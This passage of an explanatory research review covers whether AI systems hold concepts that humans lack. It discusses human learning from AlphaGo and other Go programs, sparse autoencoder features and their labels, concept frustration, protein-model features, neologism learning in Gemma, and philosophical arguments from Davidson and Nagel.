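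Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Of the 15 groups that began with machines, nine used the strategy in every later generation, while six picked it up at first but later lost it. In the last generation, four steps removed from the machines, people in the machine-started groups still scored about 229 points more on average than people in the all-human groups. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of the machine-started groups described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the all-human groups.

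Because they used control groups, Brinkmann and colleagues can attribute these differences to the machines much more confidently than the chess study allows. Their experiment provides less evidence about novelty. People already know that accepting a loss now can bring a larger gain later, as when they invest money or sacrifice a chess piece, but the participants failed to apply this idea to a new task. The better strategy was also easy to recognise because players could compare scores, and about 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer they were shown.

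### Move 37

Go offers evidence from many years of professional play. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to limit its growth. Players learn from an early age to use this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

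That estimate shows how unusual the move was, but not that people lacked the concept behind it. Players already knew the shoulder hit and had a rule about where to use it. AlphaGo showed that the rule was too strict. Silver says the move was an idea that people had not known about and is now part of human Go knowledge, but Kim uses it as an example of something that players can explain afterwards but cannot generalise. Both could be right if players now consider fifth-line shoulder hits but still cannot reliably say when they work.

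Silver also gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games. During training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people did not know. Silver says professionals have since studied the new sequences and adopted them in top-level games.

### Human Go after superhuman programs

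In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for wider effects in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the superhuman program KataGo to compare each move with the best alternative it could find. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

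The researchers also identified the move at which each professional game first departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move came earlier in the game than the previous trend would predict. The quality of new moves also rose by about 1.11 points on the researchers' scale, compared with about 0.60 for other moves. New moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than others on average, and this gap shrank to 0.09.

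Players might only have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory would not help. The human moves that differed from the program's first choice, about 60% of the total, improved in quality. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves. These results suggest that players learned something general, but do not show whether they gained new concepts or better judgement about familiar ones.

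A natural experiment supports the view that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while similar players with access did. Military service may have affected their training in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

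The change looks smaller when set against a longer history of Go. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Some existing types of opening expanded slightly, but no new ones formed. Japanese professionals had changed openings far more in the early 20th century.

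Beheim mainly measured the first two moves of each game, and used the first 50 to compare broad types of opening. These measures would not detect a better choice of shoulder hit on move 37. The results are therefore compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because professionals could have learned to play much better within types of opening they already knew. Human play had also been moving towards the programs' choices before the programs existed. When researchers compared 300 years of games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the players' moves matched the program's more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. For at least some of what Go players learned, AI may have sped up discoveries that people were already making.

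## What does a feature with no English label show?

The search for new chess concepts started from moves that AlphaZero preferred. Language models deal with almost everything people write about, so researchers usually study them more broadly. They break the activations of a whole layer into thousands of features and ask what each one responds to. Some features never get a convincing English label. These are an obvious place to look for concepts that only machines have, but a feature can also lack a good label for other reasons, most of which involve no gap in human understanding.

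### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each activation in a layer is the output of one neuron. The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it strongly and see what they have in common. This rarely works for language models, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation that a model encodes more features than it has neurons. It represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and different patterns share neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

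*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) measured the problem in ESM-2, a model that learns about proteins by predicting hidden amino acids, the units proteins are made of. Each layer had 320 neurons, of which at most 46 clearly matched a known biological concept, and these neurons covered only 15 concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each layer as 10,240 features, of which up to 2,548 matched a known concept, and these features covered up to 143 concepts.

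### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large set of features, known as a dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The encoding step turns a list of activations *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ is a table of learned weights, b₁ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoding step multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with another offset, to get an approximation of the original activations:

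x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, the L1 norm of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

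For example, suppose a layer has two activations, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4. It could also use the third feature alone at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are exact. But if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

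Real dictionaries are much larger. Kim, Lee and colleagues studied one in *DECODE* (2026) that rewrites 3,584 activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B as 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of a dictionary's features are active on any one input. Some autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for the protein model ESMC that allows exactly 64 of its 16,384 features to be active at a time.

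Nobody specifies which features the autoencoder should find, so a dictionary could include a concept that people lack. But training selects features that can rebuild activations using only a few at a time, which doesn't guarantee that they mean anything. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, so the same column could help rebuild many words, but it would reveal nothing about what those words mean. Grindrod accepts that many features seem interpretable, which suggests that dictionaries contain more than reusable pieces without meaning.

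### How a feature gets a label

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common procedure. Researchers take 50,000 short pieces of web text and record how strongly a feature activates on each word or part of a word. They show GPT-4 five of the pieces that activate the feature most and ask it to explain when the feature is active. GPT-3.5 then uses this explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other pieces, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a simpler score, the share of new texts for which a model correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

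Few features have no label at all, because a labelling model will normally give a description when asked for one. In practice, a feature is called unlabelled when all its labels predict its activity badly.

Estimates of how many features this includes depend on who judges. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, scored labels for 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million. About 65% of the labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1. But the researchers had started with 10,000 features and dropped nearly 80% of them because they were rarely active or did not respond to shortened versions of the example texts.

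Kim, Lee and colleagues found more failures when they asked people to judge the labels. Three language models labelled each of the 16,384 features. Three experts independently judged about 100 features each by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Only 45% to 51% of the features were rated as well explained.

That range is only a rough estimate, because the classifier was weak. The team compared the classifier's judgements with a more careful assessment of 233 features, which one researcher made with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier's judgements scored 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65. Automatic scores alone would have been worse in one important way, because they classed as well explained 58% of the features that the researcher judged to be noise.

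### Five explanations of an unlabelled feature

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller missed a familiar concept | Try other descriptions on new inputs chosen to tell them apart | A familiar description predicts when the feature is active |
| The feature is a fragment or a blend | Train dictionaries of other sizes, and repeat the training | The feature merges with others, splits or disappears |
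| The feature has a computational role | Remove it and watch the next layers | The flow of information changes in the same way whatever the subject |
| The feature is noise | Repeat the training, and remove the feature | It does not return, and removing it has no consistent effect |
| People lack the concept | Teach people with examples, then ask them to sort new cases | They improve, and no familiar description works as well |

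A feature's simple description can be hard to find. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 labelled "references to coffee" and found that it was also active on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin", which supports the new description. A researcher who knew only that the coffee label didn't fit text about funerals might have suspected a strange new category.

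Other labels are too narrow or simply wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a feature that picks out references to Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic label is about the names of researchers and scientific authors. People also miss patterns. One expert in the study by Kim, Lee and colleagues rejected the label "missing" for a feature after finding few matches, then noticed that the examples included paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The experts concluded that the labellers had overlooked a pattern in only 5% to 9% of all features, but they found these cases the hardest to judge.

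Fragments are harder to detect because each one can look sensible by itself. In the same study, one feature was active on "state", and another was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". An expert noticed the odd boundary only by reading the two sets of examples together. The experts found between 18 and 57 features divided in this arbitrary way. But they compared only features with similar directions in a single dictionary, so they could not see what a dictionary of another size would have split or merged.

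Tian and colleagues developed a test for fragments, features that cover only part of a concept, that needs no label. They gave a language model 15 examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the failures were not due to poor texts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million features, which suggests that larger dictionaries contain more fragments.

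The same test can help find promising unlabelled features. If a language model can continue a pattern but no label captures it, the feature may represent a real grouping that is hard to put into words. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity and low label scores, and most looked interpretable, so the labelling had failed on ordinary concepts. Low sensitivity is harder to interpret, because a language model that lacked the concept would also write bad examples.

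Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they repeat the training, since two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that features shared by more training runs tended to have better labels, but many features that appeared in only one run also had high-scoring labels. A feature's absence from a second dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that it is meaningless. Some researchers conclude that features are not canonical units, meaning that no dictionary gives the one correct list of a network's concepts.

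Features that may blend several concepts present a similar difficulty. Ronge and colleagues found a feature that was active on exposure to danger, exposure to new ideas and the exposure of a photograph, and could not tell whether it combined several concepts or just had a bad label. The overlap between two features' directions is a poor guide on its own to how much they interact. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures interaction by multiplying this overlap by how often both features are active and by how strong they are when active together. If their strengths are similar, two features with an overlap of 0.5 that occur together in one text in a thousand interact less than two with an overlap of 0.1 that occur together in one text in five.

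Some features may affect how a model processes text without representing anything in the world. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared the directions of features with the weights that two sizes of Gemma 2 use to predict words. Only about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of words, although this figure depends on the researchers' thresholds. Other features influenced attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on at each point. Removing features that seemed to focus attention on a few targets changed attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing comparable features.

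These experiments are good evidence that some features help direct attention. They don't show that the remaining three quarters have no content, because a feature could represent a topic or a tone without favouring particular words. A feature can also both represent content and direct attention. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, features that recognised particular words sometimes played a larger part in attention than other features did. A person who learned what an attention feature does would understand the model better, but might not gain a new concept that applies to anything else.

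In the study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, experts classed 43% to 46% of the features as noise, far more than they assigned to any other kind of failure. They used this label when they could see no coherent pattern in the examples. A person looking at examples of a concept they lack would also see no pattern, so some of the features classed as noise could represent such concepts. Nothing in the results suggests that any do, but the experts' method could not have revealed them.

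Researchers can estimate how much of a dictionary is meaningless by repeating the analysis on a network whose weights have been shuffled, which erases what it learned. Simon and Zou did this with ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network. None of the new features matched a complex biological concept, but hundreds still matched single amino acids. Simple patterns in the data can therefore produce interpretable features without any learning by the network, while the more complex matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

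To show that people lack a concept, researchers would need to do more than rule out the other explanations. They could adapt the grandmaster study by teaching people with texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and by adding a control group, which the original study lacked. None of the studies above ran this test on features without good labels.

The test could miss the concepts most foreign to people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that no one can effectively translate into human terms. People could not learn these from examples, so researchers would have to check whether the feature reappeared in new dictionaries and had consistent effects on the model. The paper argues that interpretability research rests on a conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how neural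 networks behave.

Researchers may also fail to label a feature because they are using the wrong tool. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, reading the texts that activate a feature may not reveal a difference that would appear if researchers changed the feature's strength. The paper also warns of the opposite mistake of seeing familiar concepts in unfamiliar structure. People made this mistake with older programs that sorted documents into topics, when they gave meaningful names to arbitrary clusters.

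### Finding concepts that researchers did not think of

Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on some practical tasks. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers did no better with features than with the original activations. In another, prompting a model worked better than changing a feature for making it write about a chosen subject. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave this research a lower priority.

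Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these tasks don't test what autoencoders are best at. In them, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or make the model use it. Autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, in one study, researchers looked for features that predicted how many readers a news headline would attract, then had a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

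Peng and colleagues also describe a model that wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it. Few people would have known to look for the "rabbit" feature at that point.

Both discoveries involve familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues say that an "unknown" concept is one the researcher could not have specified beforehand, and that it may be as ordinary as surprise. Their case for autoencoders also depends on labels. Once someone has described a concept, researchers can look for it directly in the data, so it matters less if the original feature was unreliable. They can't do this for a feature without a description. Autoencoders can give researchers a list of candidate concepts, but the best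 evidence for their usefulness comes from concepts people already had.

### Concept frustration

An apparent conflict between familiar concepts might also be a sign that a concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The traveller can't make sense of this without the concept of depth on a round Earth.

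To look for such conflicts, the researchers represent each human concept as a direction in the space of activations and compare it with the features in a dictionary. Similarity ranges from −1 for opposed directions to 1 for matching ones. If A and B are human concepts and F is a machine feature, there is concept frustration when

sign(similarity of A and B) ≠ sign(similarity of A and F × similarity of B and F)

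Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.6, and a feature for depth has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them. The product of the feature's two similarities is +0.2, while the similarity between the polar distances is negative, so the three are frustrated. The size of the product, 0.2, measures how strong the conflict is. For each pair of human concepts, the researchers use the feature with the largest conflict.

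The problem appeared only when the researchers adjusted the ordinary measure of similarity between directions to give more weight to those that affect a model's predictions in borderline cases. With this adjustment, frustration was higher in 50 simulations of a round Earth than in 50 of a flat one. In other simulations, frustration reduced the accuracy of models that could use only the known concepts, but had little effect on models that could use all the activations.

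They then tried two real tasks. One model used only positive and negative sentiment to detect sarcastic headlines. These usually oppose each other, but both increase with intensity. Adding intensity as a third concept reduced the frustration between the first two. Adding a concept for wing pattern had the same effect in a model that distinguished gulls from terns. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

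In each test, the researchers withheld a familiar concept and checked whether they could detect its absence. They have not used the method to discover a concept that people lack. Conflicts can also arise by accident, especially in a large dictionary, and a missing concept that fits neatly with the known ones would cause none. Still, unlike a bad label, frustration gives a separate reason to think that the human concepts are incomplete. An unlabelled feature that caused a strong conflict would be a better candidate for further study than one chosen at random.

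### Protein features and missing database entries

The clearest confirmed discoveries come from biology. Simon and Zou compared the features from ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot, a database of the known parts and functions of proteins. One feature was active on a single amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot listed this pattern in every protein that strongly activated the feature except one. They checked that protein in a second database, InterPro, and found that it did contain a Nudix motif. They confirmed a missing Swiss-Prot entry for another protein region, peptidase S1, in the same way.

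The researchers could confirm the finding because the feature closely matched a known concept and made a specific prediction about one protein, which they could check against an independent source. A feature in a language model, including one that responds to moral subject matter, seldom has such a source. But the discovery is also limited, because biologists already had the concept of a Nudix box and the feature only revealed an unrecorded instance of it.

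A third feature suggested where certain bacterial proteins bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou inferred these sites from a similar protein whose binding sites were known, and they say the new ones need further validation. Even if the sites are correct, they would be new examples of a familiar concept.

Biologists can have a concept for a feature in ESM-2 even when it matches nothing in Swiss-Prot. Swiss-Prot's concepts matched less than 20% of the features, but one of the unmatched features responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral structure biologists had already named. Simon and Zou also used the language model Claude to describe a sample of 1,200 features, and its descriptions predicted the features' activity on new proteins well, with a median correlation of 0.72.

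The number of matches also depends on the model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the smallest version of ESM-2 with one several hundred times larger. Features from the large model matched 233 of 476 known concepts, while those from the small one matched at most 95. For ESMC, a team of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features, so none is unlabelled. Each description still needs to be tested before anyone can rely on it.

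*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features associated with the stability of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, at high temperatures. Some features correspond to known causes of stability, while others point to amino acids that no one had previously linked to it. These new links are unconfirmed, and experts had to interpret the features by hand. Researchers could test the links by changing the amino acids in a real nanobody and measuring the temperature at which it unfolds. If the predictions held, biologists would still have to work out whether the amino acids follow a new principle or a known one.

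## Can a concept without a word be named and explained?

If researchers found a concept that people lack, they would need a way to refer to it and explain it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing a word for it. They treat interpretability as a communication problem in which people need to teach machines human concepts and learn the machines' concepts. They argue that existing words are poorly suited to both because people and machines group things differently, and they expect these differences to grow as machines become more capable.

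### The case for new words

Using a familiar word for a machine's concept can hide differences between it and the human concept. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from the human concept of sentiment in ways no one has worked out.

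A new name can also mislead, because it suggests that a feature is a single concept. A feature without a good label may be a fragment of a concept, a blend of several, or noise. Researchers should therefore have some evidence that a feature represents a coherent grouping before they name it.

A new word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think that successful new words, such as "doomscroll", fall between these extremes. They expect useful words for machine concepts to do the same, leaving out most of the detail of a network's calculations but revealing more than its outputs do.

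The main objection to coining new words for these concepts is that longer descriptions in existing words would be enough. One reply is that we need the word "house", but this shows only that using a longer description instead would be inconvenient. Researchers can partly test whether a description leaves anything out by teaching a language model a new word, then checking whether a description in ordinary English affects the model in the same way.

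### Adding one word to a model

Before a language model processes a word, it turns the word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. For each of seven concepts, they took 700 questions and added a request for a certain kind of answer, using the new word in place of an adjective. They paired each request with an answer that showed the concept, such as a reply in a single sentence, and with one of Gemma's ordinary answers. They then trained the new word's embedding to make the first kind of answer more probable and the second less so, without giving Gemma a definition.

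The researchers then measured how far the new word moved Gemma from its original behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (target score − original score)

For example, Gemma's answers originally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap. A result above 100% means the answers went beyond the training examples.

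They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. In one version, they asked for synonyms. In another, they asked Gemma 12 questions, such as what kind of answers the word describes, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction.

A model can easily make up a definition, so the researchers tested the results with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the longer description, then measured how much of the gap the replacement closed.

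| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the long descriptions closed 83%. Most of that difference comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the averages are 90% for the new words and 92% for the descriptions. A description usually controlled the model about as well as a new word for these concepts, which supports the objection that existing vocabulary is enough.

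### Good scores for bad descriptions

A description can pass plug-in evaluation without being accurate. In the training examples for wrong answers, the model's replies were factually wrong or otherwise badly flawed. The description that closed 127% of the gap instead called for replies that were often a single random word or string of characters, with spelling mistakes and no coherent explanations. Such replies score well because they are certainly wrong, but the description would mislead readers about what the training examples had in common.

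It is also unclear how much the descriptions depend on Gemma's ability to report what it has learned. The new word appeared in the questions, so it could affect the style of Gemma's replies as well as their content. The researchers suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" and included that in the description. If so, Gemini was describing Gemma's behaviour from the outside, as a person could.

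The synonyms for the frequent use of "like" have a different problem, which is that they seem to describe the trained word's starting point instead of what it came to mean. Training started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. None of these closed more than 5% of the gap.

### The word "lack"

The strangest result came from the new word for single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma wrongly explained the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. The researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. One answer, a recipe for tiramisu, consisted largely of "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to single-sentence answers.

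The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new embedding. The median length of its answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they reliably produce a behaviour in models, even though the word and the behaviour seem unrelated to people.

Not every odd word has this effect. "Record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the same new word, barely changed the length of its answers. But the researchers relied on their own judgment that people would not connect "lack" with brevity, and a person given such a strange request might also guess that it called for a short answer. Google makes both models, so similar training could explain why they react alike.

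A machine-only synonym is also different from a machine-only concept. People already have the concept of a short answer and several words for it. Gemma and Gemini respond to an extra word that people wouldn't use that way. This is a good reason to be careful with labels, because a familiar word can affect a model in unfamiliar ways, but it doesn't show that people lack a concept.

### Words for a machine's own standards

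The seven concepts in the main experiment were all human ones, which the researchers could state in a line or two when they generated the training examples. The same is true of five other, more complicated concepts they tested, such as references to islands. The results show that a model can learn a word for a concept without being given a definition and can often help produce a usable description, but they do not show that it could do so for a concept no person could state.

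In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found little need for a new word when a plain instruction was available. They taught the model Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. The first word closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction. The second closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction.

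They also found that the words combined poorly, although ease of combination is one of the main advantages claimed for new words. When a prompt used both words, the answers were still short, but the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23.4% of the gap. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues raised the average score for pairs of words from 52% to 76% by training each word in several different phrasings.

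Two experiments came closer to a machine's own concept. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma generate several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word was meant to stand for what Gemma counts as a good answer. When asked for "extremely [new word]" answers, Gemma wrote answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not [new word]" answers. Gemma answered a request for a good tiramisu recipe in effusive language and refused a request for a bad one. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the ones it revealed were easy to describe.

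In the other experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when prompted with five examples instead. The concept is easy to define, but the definition probably wouldn't enable people to sort new cases, because they would still struggle to tell which of two answers Gemini would rate as more probable. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma, and did not try to teach people the concept.

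### Teaching people

A trained embedding doesn't help a person, who would see only a list of numbers. People have to learn what the word stands for from a description, examples or both. The four grandmasters had only examples, with AlphaZero's moves as solutions, but examples don't always teach better than descriptions.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, 2018) reports an experiment in which people could not learn a relational concept (one that depends on how things relate to each other) from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had a definition that a computer program had learned. Some concepts may therefore be hard for people to discover but easy to understand. For a machine's concept of this kind, a good description could help people more than a large set of prototypes.

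In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning with three levels. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a weak learner improves its predictions by studying data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also communicates what it has learned to people, who then do measurably better at the task than they would from studying the data alone. King argues that this standard lets researchers test the quality of an explanation, which matters because language models can produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached a conclusion.

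Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the standard as a difference between two groups drawn at random from the same population. One group studies examples alone and the other studies the machine's explanation. Both then tackle new cases without the study materials:

effect = (average score with the explanation) − (average score from examples alone)

A machine can count as ultra-strong only if the effect is positive and too large to attribute to chance. The grandmaster study could not have met this standard, because it had no second group.

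Ai and colleagues used the standard to test explanations written by language models. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. A program learned this strategy, language models turned it into explanations, and the researchers checked the highest-rated ones for errors before choosing which to use.

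Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. They took tests on circuits and on two similar problems, finding a blockage in a system of pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any task. Yet language models acting as judges had rated explanations produced this way above simpler ones that had helped people in earlier studies.

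Among the 56 people who did best on their first circuit problem, those with an expert's explanation outperformed those without one by about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations gave this group no advantage. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive. They think the experts' explanations worked better because they kept to the central rule, while the language models' explanations were long for such a simple task.

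A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that a machine's explanations of a simple two-player game improved people's play only if they were within a "cognitive window", a limit on how demanding an explanation can be for the learner. People given explanations outside the window played significantly worse than those who had taught themselves. Hewitt and colleagues similarly expect a new word to succeed only if its concept is just beyond what people already understand, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

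Even an explanation that helps people may not describe the machine's concept, because it could teach them a different idea that is useful for the same task. Plug-in evaluation has the opposite weakness, since a description that controls a model may teach people nothing. A description would be much harder to dismiss if it both reproduced the machine's behaviour and helped people sort new cases as the machine does. None of these studies applied both tests to the same concept.

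### Concepts that no one could translate

The difficulties so far have been practical, but some philosophers have asked whether a concept could be impossible to translate into human language at all. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against a strong version of this idea, in which a whole system of concepts would be untranslatable.

Davidson assumes that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. If some creatures had a language no one could translate, we would need a reason to call it a language, and the usual one is that it organises the world or fits the evidence. But organising requires separate things to organise, just as a person can organise a closet only by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. A language that sorted familiar things would have much in common with ours. As for fitting the evidence,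 a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory.

A foreign scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson replies that we do not understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must state when each of its sentences is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German sentence, so we could not complete the statement without a translation.

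Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently. He argues that to interpret other people, we have to assume they are right about most things. If a friend points at a ketch (a type of sailing boat) and calls it a yawl, the friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. Davidson thinks no general principle can settle whether such differences lie in people's beliefs or in their concepts. But he accepts that one language can have a word that matches nothing in another. We can make sense of such a local gap because we understand most of the rest of the language.

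Other philosophers dispute how much the argument proves. Wang, in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, holds that it refutes only one notion of a conceptual scheme, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that alternative schemes could exist even if every language is translatable.

Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson on broader grounds in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argues that people whose mental age never passes nine cannot understand some truths that other adults can, and that there could be beings as far above ordinary adults as those adults are above a nine-year-old, who might understand things we never could (Edward 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*). Nagel concludes that reality may include things humans cannot conceive of, and that it would be self-important to suppose otherwise.

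Edward finds this picture intuitive but points out that Nagel doesn't answer Davidson's argument about truth and translation. Edward also thinks the two positions are compatible. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain why, using only words the child knows, but the child will never be able to follow the explanation. The child's language can express a truth that the child can't understand. Davidson could accept that people are sometimes in the same position.

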